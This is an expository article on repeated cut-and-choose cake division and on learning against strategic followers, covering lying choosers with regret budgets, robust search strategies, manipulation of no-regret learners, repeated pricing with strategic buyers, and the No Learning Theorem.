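Suppose Bob means to take the better piece but picks the wrong one at random in one round out of ten. A five-cut search then has a 41% chance of including at least one mistake. If Alice makes each cut nine times and goes by his majority choice, the chance that it is wrong at any one cut is below one in 1,000. She may need more repeats near Bob's midpoint, where the pieces are almost equal and mistakes are more likely. His mistakes also continue after the search, however well she has searched. At a cut of 0.65625, each one leaves her 0.313 worse off, so an error rate of one in ten loses her an average of 0.031 a round.

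Bob can choose which cuts to lie about. If he lies every time Alice cuts at 0.625, she can't find the truth by repeating that cut and taking the majority answer. Repetition works against him only because each lie loses him twice his value for the cake between the cut and his midpoint, so the limit on his regret also limits how often he can lie. With a regret exponent α of 1/2, he can lose on the order of 100 over 10,000 rounds, enough for about 800 lies at 0.625.

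Brânzei and Phillips compare Alice's task to a problem called corrupted bandits, in which a learner tries out options with random rewards while an adversary falsifies some of the rewards. The adversary's budget in that problem limits how much he can change the learner's rewards, whereas Bob's budget limits only his own losses, which can be far smaller than the harm he does to Alice.

### A search that withstands lies

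Brânzei and colleagues designed a slower search for an Alice who knows that Bob's regret grows no faster than T^α.

1. Alice divides the current interval, at first the whole cake, into six parts of equal value to her. This gives her five places to cut.
2. She cuts at each place about T^((1+α)/2) times and notes which side Bob takes more often.
3. Going from left to right, the majority answers should change once, from "right" to "left". She keeps the part where they change and one part on each side of it. If they change at the very end of the interval, she keeps the three parts nearest that end.
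4. She repeats steps 1 to 3 on the new interval, which is worth half as much to her, until its value is down to a few times T^((α−1)/2) × log T.
5. In every remaining round, she cuts at the end of the interval nearer her own midpoint. If her midpoint is inside the interval, she cuts there.

Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and Bob is willing to lose at most 1 in total, so α is 0. Alice makes each cut 1,000 times. To reverse the majority at 1/2, Bob would have to lie 500 times and lose 0.5 each time, or 250 altogether. He can lie 500 times and stay within his limit only if he loses at most 0.002 each time, which requires a cut within 0.0007 of his midpoint. At most one of Alice's five cuts can be that close, and it must border the part that contains his midpoint. Alice keeps an extra part on each side so that she does not discard his midpoint.

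In the first stage, one of her cuts falls on Bob's midpoint of 2/3, so he loses nothing by giving either answer there. If most of his answers at that cut are "right", she keeps the cake from 1/2 to 1. If most are "left", she keeps the cake from 1/3 to 5/6. Either way, the interval she keeps contains 2/3.

If Bob takes the right piece at every tie and otherwise answers truthfully, Alice finishes her search after four stages and 20,000 rounds and settles on a cut at 0.646. Her regret over the whole game is about 26,000, compared with at most 22 for the ordinary search against a truthful Bob and 167,000 if she always cuts at 1/2.

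### What a lie costs each player

Theorem 1 of Brânzei and colleagues applies when 0 ≤ α < 1. If Alice knows α, she can keep her regret to at most order T^((1+α)/2) × log T. She cannot improve the exponent, because some Bob with that α can force her regret to at least order T^((1+α)/2). Even when α is 0, the bound is about √T, far more than the log T she loses to a fully myopic Bob. But the exponent is always below 1, so her average payoff still approaches her Stackelberg value.

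Bob can do this much damage because, when the cut is near his midpoint, a lie loses him little but loses Alice a lot. At a cut of 0.65625, the two pieces are worth 0.516 and 0.484 to him, so he loses 0.031 by lying. Alice gets 0.344 instead of 0.656, a loss of 0.313. At a cut of 0.666, he loses only 0.002 and she loses 0.332.

To make the most of this, Bob acts as though his midpoint were slightly closer to Alice's. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and α is 1/2. Bob pretends that his midpoint is 0.567. Whenever Alice cuts between 0.567 and 2/3, he takes the left piece, until he has done so 1,000 times. He loses at most 0.30 each time he takes the worse piece, so he loses at most 300 in total. If Alice cuts in that range 1,000 times, she falls at least 0.233 short of her Stackelberg value each time, or at least 233 altogether. If she cuts there less often, she never gets more than 0.567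 in any round, and her regret is at least 1,000.

This protection fades as the game gets longer, because the distance between his pretended and real midpoints must shrink in proportion to T^((α−1)/2). With α at 1/2, that distance is 0.1 over 10,000 rounds but only 0.01 over 100 million. Bob's total savings still grow with the length of the game, but he saves less on each cake. To keep a fixed share of the surplus indefinitely, he needs a budget that grows in proportion to T, or nearly so. With a fully proportional budget, he could alternate between sides regardless of his tastes.

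Bob loses less by lying if he hardly values the cake near his midpoint. In one example from Brânzei and colleagues, his midpoint is 1/2, and his density falls rapidly towards zero just to the right of it. Alice's midpoint is 2/3 and her Stackelberg value is 0.75. Over a million rounds, Bob can limit her to 0.68 a round by acting as though his midpoint were 0.546, while giving up at most 1,000 in total. Alice's regret is then at least of order T/log T, even if she knows α. Theorem 1 excludes this case by requiring Bob's density to stay above a fixed positive bound.

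The theorem describes how fast regret grows, and its guarantees are weak in games of ordinary length. With the constants in the proof, Alice's guarantee against the Bob in the main example becomes better than safe play only after about 1.2 million rounds if α is 0, and after nearly 40 trillion if α is 1/2.

### When Alice does not know the budget

If Alice does not know α, she can repeat each cut so many times that, whatever α is, a chooser whose total loss from lying is of order T^α cannot lie often enough to mislead her. Her regret is then at most of order T/log T. Her average regret per round still goes to zero, but so slowly that halving it requires squaring the number of rounds.

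She can't safely aim for anything much better. Suppose her strategy keeps her regret below √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds, against a truthful Bob whose midpoint is 2/3. Every time she cuts between 2/3 and 5/6, this Bob takes the left piece and she loses at least 1/3, so she can make at most 3,000 such cuts.

Now suppose that Bob's midpoint is 5/6, but he behaves as though it were 2/3 and is prepared to lie up to 3,000 times. Alice sees the same answers as before, so she makes the same cuts, and Bob never needs more than 3,000 lies to keep up the pretense. She gets at most 2/3 a round when she could have had 5/6, and she loses at least 167,000 over the game. The same argument works for any guarantee of order T^β with β below 1. To check whether Bob is truthful, Alice has to make many cuts that are wasted if he is, so a strategy that makes them can't perform very well against a truthful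 Bob.

### Lying when there are more cuts

Extra cuts give Bob more opportunities to lie. Brânzei and Phillips again have Alice repeat each division and follow his majority choice. They also have her shift her final cuts in Bob's favour, so that he would lose about ε each time he refused the piece she wants him to take. After she has settled on those cuts, he can lie only about T^α/ε times if he is to keep his total loss from lying to about T^α.

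Up to constants and logarithms, the exponents come from a trade-off. Alice must repeat a division about T^α/ε times to get an answer she can trust to within ε, and she then loses about ε per round for the rest of the game.

With one cut, her regret is therefore about T^α/ε + Tε, which is smallest when ε is near T^((α−1)/2). Her regret is then about T^((1+α)/2), as in Theorem 1. With two cuts, she must search once for each of about 1/ε positions of the left cut, so the first term becomes T^α/ε² and her smallest regret is about T^((2+α)/3).

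With three or more cuts, the cutter measures how much Bob values each strip of width η. She has to measure each strip to within about η², because the errors add up along the cake. There are about 1/η strips, so the search takes about T^α/η³ rounds. With the best choice of η, her regret is about T^((3+α)/4).

| | Myopic Bob | α = 0 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | log T | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) |
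| Two cuts | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |
| Three or more cuts | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) to T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) to T^(7/8) |

The two-cut exponent is the best possible. For three or more cuts, Brânzei and Phillips prove only that the exponent is at least (2+α)/3, so the table gives a range. Their proof uses the Bob with a hidden spike in his preferences, who now pretends he has no spike. Alice has to test every possible location of the spike many times before Bob reaches his limit on taking the worse piece.

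If Alice does not know α, she can still keep her regret to order T/log T, but any guarantee of order T^β again exposes her to losses proportional to T. In that proof, the deceptive Bob has densities of 0.25 on the left half and 1.75 on the right, but he acts as if they were 0.5 and 1.5, like the Bob in the main example. Alice loses 1/21 of her value for the cake in every round.

### Choosers who follow a learning rule

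Bob's budget is a special case of a no-regret rule, under which a player's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Many computer programs that bid in auctions or set prices follow such a rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what happens when a leader plans ahead against a learner that uses one. In the basic version, both players move at the same time.

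The results depend on how regret is defined. External regret is the difference between what the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round and what it earned. Swap regret is calculated separately for each action, as the extra amount the learner would have earned by playing the best single replacement in every round where it chose that action. These amounts are then added up over all actions.

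The cake papers compare Bob with someone who takes the better piece in every round, which is a stricter standard than external regret. Suppose Alice alternates between cuts at 0.5 and 0.8, and Bob always takes the right piece. He gets 0.525 a round on average. Always taking the left piece would give him 0.475, so he has no external regret. But he could have averaged 0.725 by taking the right piece at 0.5 and the left piece at 0.8, so his regret by the stricter standard grows by 0.2 a round. Brânzei and colleagues leave open how Alice would do against a Bob who meets only a weaker standard such as external regret.

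*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) measures a player's regret separately in each context. If every cut position were a context, Bob's best fixed reply in each would be to take the piece he prefers, so the measure would match his regret in the cake game.

The choice of measure matters because a leader can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with no external regret. Hartline gives an example in which the leader plays Up or Down and the learner plays Left, Mid or Right. Each cell below shows the leader's payoff first. The value 0.1 replaces a small payoff in the original example.

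| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, starting with Left. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds, after which Left would have earned the learner a total of 50, Right 0 and Mid −500. The leader then switches to Down. After 50 rounds Left has lost its advantage, and the learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, which earns the leader 900. Mid would be the best reply in those rounds, but the learner doesn't choose it because of its losses in the first 500.

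The learner earns 0 over the whole game, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in each round when it played Right. A learner that kept its swap regret low would soon have switched to Mid.

In some games, the trick works against any "mean-based" rule, which rarely plays an action whose record is clearly worse than another's. Exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule, is mean-based. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a rule with no swap regret keeps the leader from averaging more than the Stackelberg value. If the learner has only two actions, no external regret is enough. That applies to Bob if he has to name a side before he sees the cut, at least if Alice chooses from a finite list of cuts.

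*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse: for any learner whose swap regret grows in proportion to T, there is a game in which a leader beats the Stackelberg value by an amount also proportional to T. The game is rather artificial, with 2^N actions for the leader if the learner has N. Hartline notes that low swap regret is not always enough to protect a learner who has private information.

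In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader can earn only a little more than the game's value. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that earn as much extra as the learner's regret bound allows, up to a constant factor. Against a well-tuned learner, the extra is on the order of √T over T rounds, or about 0.001 a round over a million rounds.

In the cake game, a Bob with low regret by the stricter standard is safe from this kind of manipulation. In the main example, Alice gets more than 2/3 only when Bob takes the worse piece, and her excess is at most a third of what he gives up. But no guarantee about his regret keeps her below her Stackelberg value. As Hartline explains, a leader who repeats the Stackelberg strategy will eventually teach any no-regret learner to give the Stackelberg reply.

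### Steering a learner with unknown payoffs

That strategy requires the leader to know the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a leader who doesn't know these payoffs can't always work them out. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner can make the leader's regret grow in proportion to T in one of the two games.

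This does not conflict with Alice's guarantee of T/log T, because that guarantee assumes that Bob's budget is of order T^α for some α below 1. The condition on a general no-regret rule is looser, since its regret only has to grow more slowly than T. If Bob's budget could be that large, the Bob who pretends that his midpoint is 2/3 would defeat any strategy Alice chose.

A leader who can estimate the learner's payoffs accurately enough does much better. Zhang and colleagues show that if the learner's regret is at most of order f(T), the leader can keep its own regret to order √(T × f(T)), plus the regret incurred in making the estimate. When f(T) is T^α, the first term is T^((1+α)/2), as in the one-cut game. The leader achieves this much as Alice does, by stopping slightly short of the point where the learner would switch.

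Some learning rules reveal the learner's payoffs. If a learner with two actions always moves towards the one that would have done better against the leader's last move, the leader can find the learner's switching point by binary search. Zhang and colleagues also study a learner that adds random noise to its updates to hide its payoffs. If the leader knows the rest of the update rule, it can remove the noise by averaging over many rounds. This adds about T^(2/3) to the leader's regret, less than the T^(3/4) it already has when the learner's regret is of order √T.

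### The cost of computing the best manipulation

Planning the leader's best sequence of moves can be very hard, even when the leader knows the learner's payoffs and rule. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked whether an efficient method exists against mean-based learners. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of these learners, any efficient method falls short of the best sequence by an amount proportional to T in some games, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the leader randomises its moves. But in zero-sum games, a leader can come within the learner's regret of the best possible total by playing the best reply to the learner's current strategy each round.

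*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) explores a possible way around the difficulty, in which the leader receives advice about the learner's algorithm and uses it as a simpler model to plan against.

A chooser like Bob can't rely on this difficulty for protection. In the hard games that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct, the number of actions can grow with the length of the game, but Bob always chooses between just two pieces. Assos and colleagues also note that a leader who knows the payoffs in an ordinary finite game can compute the Stackelberg strategy efficiently. It is hard to get more than the Stackelberg value, but Bob has already lost his whole surplus when Alice gets that much.

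## Can a chooser who plans ahead make learning about him useless?

A chooser with a limit on his regret can lie only a limited number of times. A Bob who wants to maximize his total over the whole game has no such limit. He lies whenever he expects to gain more later than he loses now, and he needs very few lies against Alice's plain binary search.

### Pretending to have other tastes

In the table below, Alice runs the five-cut search from the 100-round example. Bob's midpoint is still 2/3, but he answers as if it were 0.55.

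| Round | Alice cuts at | Bob prefers | Bob takes | Bob gives up | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | right | right | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.75 | left | left | 0 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.625 | right | left | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | right | left | 0.3125 | 0.344 | 0.438 |
| 5 to 100, each | 0.53125 | right | right | 0 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Total | | | | 0.4375 | 69.7 | 52.6 |

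Bob loses a total of 0.4375 by lying twice. Alice then settles at 0.53125, where he gets 0.703 a round instead of the 0.516 he would get after answering honestly. He makes up the loss within three rounds. Over the whole game, Bob gets 69.7 instead of 52.0, and Alice gets 52.6 instead of 64.7.

He could do even better by acting as if his midpoint were just to the right of 1/2. That takes a third lie, at 0.53125, after which Alice goes back to cutting at 1/2 and his total rises to 73.7. He knows which midpoint to fake because her first cut is at her own midpoint.

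Alice can't tell from Bob's answers that he is lying, since an honest chooser with a midpoint of 0.55 would have given the same ones. But lying works only if she does not suspect him. If she did, she could repeat her cuts or wait before using his answers, and either would make lying less attractive.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives the tactic its name. The follower consistently behaves as if he had different payoffs, so the leader learns the best strategy against those payoffs instead of his real ones. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that, when the payoffs fit in a table, the follower can always compute efficiently which false payoffs serve him best.

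Deception does not always hurt the leader. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) includes an example in which the leader's estimates start out biased and the follower's manipulation happens to correct part of the bias.

### A seller and one regular buyer

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem most closely in repeated sales. In each round, a seller offers an item at a price p, and the same buyer accepts or rejects it. The item is worth v to him in every round, where v is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the seller. If he accepts, he gains v − p and she gains p. If he rejects, neither gains anything.

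A myopic buyer accepts any price below his value, so the seller can find that value by binary search. The seller first offers a price of 0.5, then 0.75 if the buyer accepts or 0.25 if he rejects.

She can do even better by approaching his value from below, because a price slightly above it loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below it loses only the difference. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe a method of this kind by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton. The seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last price he accepted and starts again with much smaller steps. Her regret grows only in proportion to log log T, which is the slowest growth possible.

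A buyer who plans ahead can defeat a seller's binary search by lying once. Suppose the item is worth 1 to him. If he is honest, he accepts 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and his total gain never exceeds 1, however many rounds they play. If he rejects the opening price, he gives up 0.5, but the seller concludes that his value is below 0.5 and never charges more than that again. Over 100 rounds he gains about 50. Each further rejection at the start halves that maximum price, so after five rejections he never pays more than 1/32. Mohri and Muñoz Medina call binary search "too aggressive" against such a buyer.

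Standard no-regret rules don't protect the seller either. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider a buyer who accepts only very low prices. The seller learns that higher prices earn nothing, so she settles on very low ones. Given his answers, no fixed price would have earned her much more, so by the usual measure she has almost no regret. Amin and colleagues therefore compare her revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned if the buyer had been honest. Alice's Stackelberg regret already uses this kind of comparison, because it depends on Bob's real midpoint, not the one he pretends to have.

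Online advertising is the main practical case. According to *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021), most people on eBay bid in only a few auctions and have little reason to look beyond the current one. But on advertising exchanges, a few firms bid on behalf of many advertisers, billions of times a day. If these firms know how the seller learns from their bids, they can change the data she learns from. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from search advertising that bidders behave strategically and that this lowers the seller's revenue.

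### The No Learning Theorem

The seller's prospects depend on how patient the buyer is. If the buyer's discount factor is γ, he gives the first round a weight of 1, the second a weight of γ, the third γ² and so on. When γ is 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10. When γ is 1, he cares equally about every round, and the weights add up to T, the number of rounds.

Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing method, there is some buyer against whom the seller's regret is at least one twelfth of this sum. When the buyer does not discount, this bound is T/12, so the seller's average regret per round never goes to zero, however long she has to learn.

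The proof turns the series of sales into a single sale. The buyer states his value, and a computer works out how a buyer with that value would best play against the seller's method over all T rounds. It then picks one round at random and applies that round's price and decision. The buyer has no reason to misstate his value, because the computer already plays as well as possible for him. If he doesn't discount future rounds, the single sale earns the seller, on average, what her method earns per round. So she can't earn more per round by learning about him than she could in one sale to a buyer she has learned nothing about, and no single sale can capture nearly the full value from every possible buyer.

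The seller can still learn a great deal about the buyer, as long as she does not use what she learns. In an example from Amin and colleagues, she draws every price at random. The buyer's answers cannot affect later prices, so he answers honestly and she soon has a good estimate of his tastes. Once she uses that estimate to set prices, he has a reason to answer differently.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, describe a related result they call the No Learning Theorem. A seller faces a single buyer who plans ahead, is as patient as she is, and has a private, fixed value for the good. She knows how likely each possible value is, announces her pricing policy in advance and keeps to it. Under these conditions, no policy earns her more on average than charging the best one-round price in every round.

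In one example, the item is equally likely to be worth 8, 35 or 96 to the buyer. The best fixed price is 96, which he pays only if the item is worth 96 to him, so the seller earns an average of 32 a round. If he refuses, she knows the price is too high, and it seems wasteful not to lower it.

Suppose the game lasts two rounds and she announces she will drop the price to 35 after a refusal. The keenest buyer gains nothing by paying 96 twice, but he gains 61 by refusing once and then paying 35. He therefore refuses as well, and her average total falls from 64 to about 23. To earn 64, she has to keep asking for 96 even when she is sure the buyer will never pay it.

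The theorem would not hold if the buyer's value changed over time. Albert and colleagues cite Marco Battaglini's work on long-term contracts between a firm and a customer whose tastes change. The best contract in that setting depends on what the customer did before.

### Reacting slowly

A buyer who discounts the future is easier to learn from, because misleading the seller means giving something up now for a reward that comes later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that the discount factor can represent the chance that he will still be in the game next round, as well as impatience. In Amin and colleagues' example, an advertiser promoting a new film has little use for advertising space long after the release. The seller in their model does not discount the future, and she exploits this difference in patience.

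The seller's general approach is to delay the buyer's reward for lying. In Amin and colleagues' method, she starts at the highest price and lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, so a buyer who holds out for a low price goes many rounds without buying. If the weights he puts on all the rounds add up to W, her regret is at most of order W√T. Her regret can be large even if the buyer is honest. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that any method that only lowers its price until the first acceptance has regret of at least order √T against some honest buyer.

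They propose a faster search in which the seller repeats each refused price for several rounds before she lowers it. Suppose the buyer values the item at 1, the opening price is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the game is long. With plain binary search, he earns a discounted total of about 0.9 by answering honestly and about 4.9 by lying once at the start. If he has to refuse 0.5 for 18 rounds before the price drops, the lie earns him only about 0.8, so he accepts at once. The repetition deters the lie by making the buyer wait, whereas in Alice's slower search it used up Bob's budget for lies.

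In *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, Drutsa (2017) found a method that never lowers its price, so refusing can only delay the next increase. Under mild assumptions about how the buyer discounts, regret grows only like log log T, as it does against a myopic buyer.

Haghtalab and colleagues extend the idea from prices to leader-follower games in general. The leader waits D rounds before she uses any answer. A lie told today then has no effect on the next D rounds. Even if it improved the follower's payoff by 1, the most he can get, in every round after that, the improvement would be worth at most

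γ^D / (1 − γ)

to him today. He will never give up more than this amount in a single round to mislead her. The table shows how long she must wait to bring it down to 0.01.

| Discount factor | Total weight of all rounds, at most | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 rounds |
| 1 | no limit | no delay is enough |

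If γ is 0.9 and Alice waits 66 rounds, Bob lies only when lying loses him less than about 0.01, so only at cuts within about 0.003 of his midpoint, 2/3. None of her five search cuts is that close, so he answers all five honestly. She can cut at 1/2 while she waits, and she settles at 0.656 in round 331. Waiting leaves her about 54 further behind her Stackelberg value, which hardly matters in a game of a million rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, she would have time to act on only one of her search cuts.

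With a delay of D rounds, a leader can run D separate searches side by side, each using every Dth round, which multiplies her regret by at most D. In some games, Haghtalab and colleagues do much better by collecting answers in batches. In one such game, a defender divides guards among n targets without knowing which ones the attacker values, and the attacker's planning adds only about n/(1 − γ) to her regret, ignoring logarithms. She doesn't need to know how patient he is, because she can run several versions with longer and longer delays and combine what they rule out.

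### Two opposite findings about equally patient players

Delay does not help against a player who does not discount future payoffs, and two recent papers seem to contradict each other on this case. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a player cannot always learn enough from a rational opponent to get her Stackelberg value. Albert and colleagues conclude that learning from a rational follower usually helps.

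In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, one player knows which game they are playing and the other has only partial information about it. Each player chooses a complete method for playing all the rounds, and a pair of methods may or may not be in equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets his Stackelberg value. But they construct a case in which no equilibrium gives the less informed player her Stackelberg value, even if she starts with almost perfect information.

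The case consists of two possible games. Her payoffs are the same in both, but the chooser's differ, so the outcome she should steer towards also differs. He prefers the first game's outcome whichever game they are in, so if she adapted to what he did, he would always act as though they were playing the first game. He would be using Bob's trick with the false midpoint, but against an opponent who knows that he has a reason to use it.

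In some equilibria the less informed player learns exactly which game is being played, but she can't profit from knowing, because if she tried to, the better informed player would switch to a method that kept her from finding out. She could get her full Stackelberg value if she learned about the game from an outside source that became more accurate over time, because his choices would no longer control what she knew.

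Albert and colleagues set a weaker standard. They count learning as effective if the leader adapts to the follower's answers and earns more than she would by repeating the best strategy she could choose before learning anything about him. She may still earn far less than she could with full knowledge. In their main proof, she plays her best fixed strategy in every round but the last, where she uses what she has learned. The follower would have to imitate a different kind of follower for the entire game to influence that one round, which isn't worthwhile if the game is long enough.

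The construction works if some group of possible followers responds to her best fixed strategy differently from all the others, and she would treat that group differently if she could identify it. Albert and colleagues drew follower payoffs at random and found that this condition is more likely to hold as the number of possible followers grows. It held in 40 of 100 random games with two possible followers and five actions per player, and in 98 of 100 with five possible followers and 15 actions per player. Learning may help in a larger share of games than this, since it can help even when the condition fails.

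Pricing fails the condition because, at the best fixed price, some possible buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing, such as one who values the item at 96 and faces a price of 96. He loses nothing by imitating a buyer with a lower value. Albert and colleagues show that changing the allowed prices in that example can remove this problem. Suppose the seller may charge only 22, 40 or 61, or a random mixture of them. A buyer with a value of 96 who faces a price of 61 gains 35 a round by buying, so he has something to lose by refusing. In a two-round game, the seller can start at 61 and drop to an average of 35 after a refusal, and he still buys at once. She earns about 26.2 a round, compared with 23.3 from the best fixed policy.

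Both papers can therefore be right. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the full Stackelberg value cannot be reached in some games, while Albert and colleagues prove that some improvement is possible in most games. The players' powers also differ. Albert and colleagues let the leader commit to a policy before the game starts, whereas in an equilibrium between two methods, she must also not want to change her method.

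An example with two possible Bobs illustrates both findings. One is the Bob of the main example, with a midpoint of 2/3, and the other is his mirror image, who prefers the left side and has a midpoint of 1/3. Alice knows she faces one or the other with equal probability, and neither discounts the future. She can't average more than 0.50 a round with any fixed cut, but she can announce the following plan for 100 rounds.

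1. She cuts at 1/2 for the first 60 rounds.
2. If Bob has taken the right piece more often, she cuts at 0.66 for the last 40 rounds. If he has taken the left piece more often, she cuts at 0.34. After a tie, she stays at 1/2.

If the Bob who prefers the right side chooses honestly, he gets 0.75 in each of the first 60 rounds and 0.51 in each of the last 40, or 65.4 in total. To pass as the Bob who prefers the left side, he would have to take the worse piece at least 31 times, which would lose him 15.5. He would then get 0.83 instead of 0.51 in each of the last 40 rounds, a gain of only 12.8. He therefore chooses honestly, and Alice gets 56.4. That is more than the 50 she could get without learning, but well below the 66.7 she could get if she knew from the start which Bob she faced.

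Alice's test cut is at her own midpoint, so she gets 0.50 whatever Bob does, while each lie loses him 0.50. A seller lacks this advantage because she can make lying expensive for the buyer only by offering him a bargain, which is expensive for her too.

The plan also depends on Alice keeping her word. After the first round she knows which type of Bob she is facing, and she would like to move the cut immediately. If Bob expects her to do so, he lies, because one lie is enough to mislead her. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Albert and colleagues cite studies of it by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, and by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, in which a worker or firm produces too little to avoid a more demanding target next time.

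Even a leader who can commit may prefer not to adapt if she wants the best guarantee in the worst case. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with one by Santiago Balseiro and colleagues, in which such a leader can do no better than repeat a fixed policy. The average gains in Albert and colleagues' simulations were modest. In random games with two possible followers, the leader averaged 0.90 in a single round and 0.95 a round over three rounds, and part of that increase may come from her power to commit rather than from learning.

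They argue that, except in pricing, researchers no longer need to assume a myopic follower to show that learning works. The assumption is still common. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) adopts it and defends it as realistic for online platforms and security problems.

### When planning ahead leads back to the favourite piece

A chooser who plans ahead can still choose honestly. In the equilibrium that Delgosha and Gohari found for their game with one safe and one risky cut, Bob always takes his favourite piece, even though he thinks through the whole game. Alice stops making the risky cut once her bad rounds outnumber her good ones.

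If Alice and Bob like different pieces, Bob's honest choice gives both of them their favourite and she keeps making the risky cut, so a lie would only hurt him. If they like the same piece, he might hope to keep her making the risky cut by sometimes leaving her that piece. Suppose it is worth 0.80 to him. Each time he leaves it to her, he gets 0.20, and that good round makes her willing to accept one more bad one, in which he gets 0.80. The two rounds give him 1.00, the same as two safe cuts, and no other pattern of lies does better.

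Delgosha and Gohari prove that this equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, meaning the two strategies remain the best replies even if both players occasionally pick the wrong action by accident. The proof requires that Alice is never sure beforehand whether Bob likes the same piece as she does.

The result depends on each lie getting Bob only one more favourable round. But if a lie misleads Alice's binary search, Bob gets a better cut in every round after the search ends.

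## Which strategies and rules keep the division even?

So far, Bob has lied only to mislead Alice about his midpoint, which worked only if she acted on the lie. He can also hold her to about half the cake, whatever she does, by ignoring his own tastes when he chooses. Brânzei and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3, and in Theorem 2 they prove that Alice can also hold Bob to about half.

### Alternating within small intervals

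The simplest way for Bob to ignore his tastes is to alternate between the right and left pieces, wherever Alice cuts. If she always cut in the same place, each player would average exactly half. But once she sees the pattern, she can cut at 1 when he is about to take the right piece and at 0 when he is about to take the left, and get the whole cake every time.

Brânzei and colleagues' strategy prevents this by alternating separately in each small part of the cake.

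1. Bob mentally divides the cake into about √T intervals that are equally valuable to him.
2. He counts how many times Alice has cut inside each interval.
3. The first time she cuts in an interval he takes the right piece, the second time the left, and so on. Cuts in other intervals make no difference.

In the main example, Alice values the cake uniformly, and Bob's density is 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right. Over 10,000 rounds he uses 100 intervals, each worth 0.01 to him. The 25 intervals in the left half are each 0.02 wide, and the 75 in the right half are each about 0.007 wide.

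From any two successive cuts in the same interval, Bob takes everything to the right of one and everything to the left of the other. Together the two pieces make one whole cake, plus or minus the strip between the cuts. That strip is worth at most 0.01 to him, so he gets at least 0.99 from the pair. Alice gets at most 1 plus her value for the interval, a total of 1.02 in the left half.

She can still use her old trick inside one interval, but she gains little from it. In the first interval, which runs from 0 to 0.02, she would cut just short of 0.02 when Bob is due to take the right piece and at 0 when he is due to take the left. She would get 0.02 and then 1, an average of 0.51.

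Some intervals may end the game with an odd number of cuts, which leaves at most 100 rounds without a partner. The proof assumes the worst about these rounds, counting nothing for Bob and a whole cake for Alice. The bounds for the whole game are

Bob's average ≥ 1/2 − 1/√T

Alice's average ≤ 1/2 + (Δ/(2δ) + 2)/√T,

where δ and Δ are the lower and upper bounds on the players' densities. In the example they are 0.5 and 1.5, so over 10,000 rounds Bob averages at least 0.49 and Alice at most 0.535. The second figure has to cover every Alice whose density stays within those bounds. An Alice with uniform density can't get more than about 0.512.

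Bob needs to know roughly how long the game will last, because the right number of intervals depends on it. With only ten intervals, the first interval would be a fifth of the cake, and Alice could average 0.60 by alternating her cuts between its two ends. With far more intervals than rounds, she could cut close to 1 in a new interval each round, and he would keep taking the small piece on the right.

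Alice can still learn Bob's tastes under this strategy. If she makes two cuts close together in a part of the cake she has not cut before, she can tell from his second choice whether they fall in the same interval. She could eventually find all the boundaries and work out his density from their spacing. This would be almost useless to her, because he does not act on his tastes.

### What an equal split does for Bob

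A myopic Bob already gets at least half in every round. Brânzei and Phillips note that he gets exactly half whenever Alice reaches her Stackelberg value. The interval strategy guarantees him slightly less than half, and it removes Alice's gains without increasing his share.

The table shows approximate averages per round over a long game in the main example.

| How they play | Alice | Bob | Combined |
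|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cuts at 1/2, Bob takes his favourite | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Alice cuts at 0.60, Bob takes his favourite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Alice finds Bob's midpoint and exploits it | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1.167 |
| Bob uses the interval strategy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

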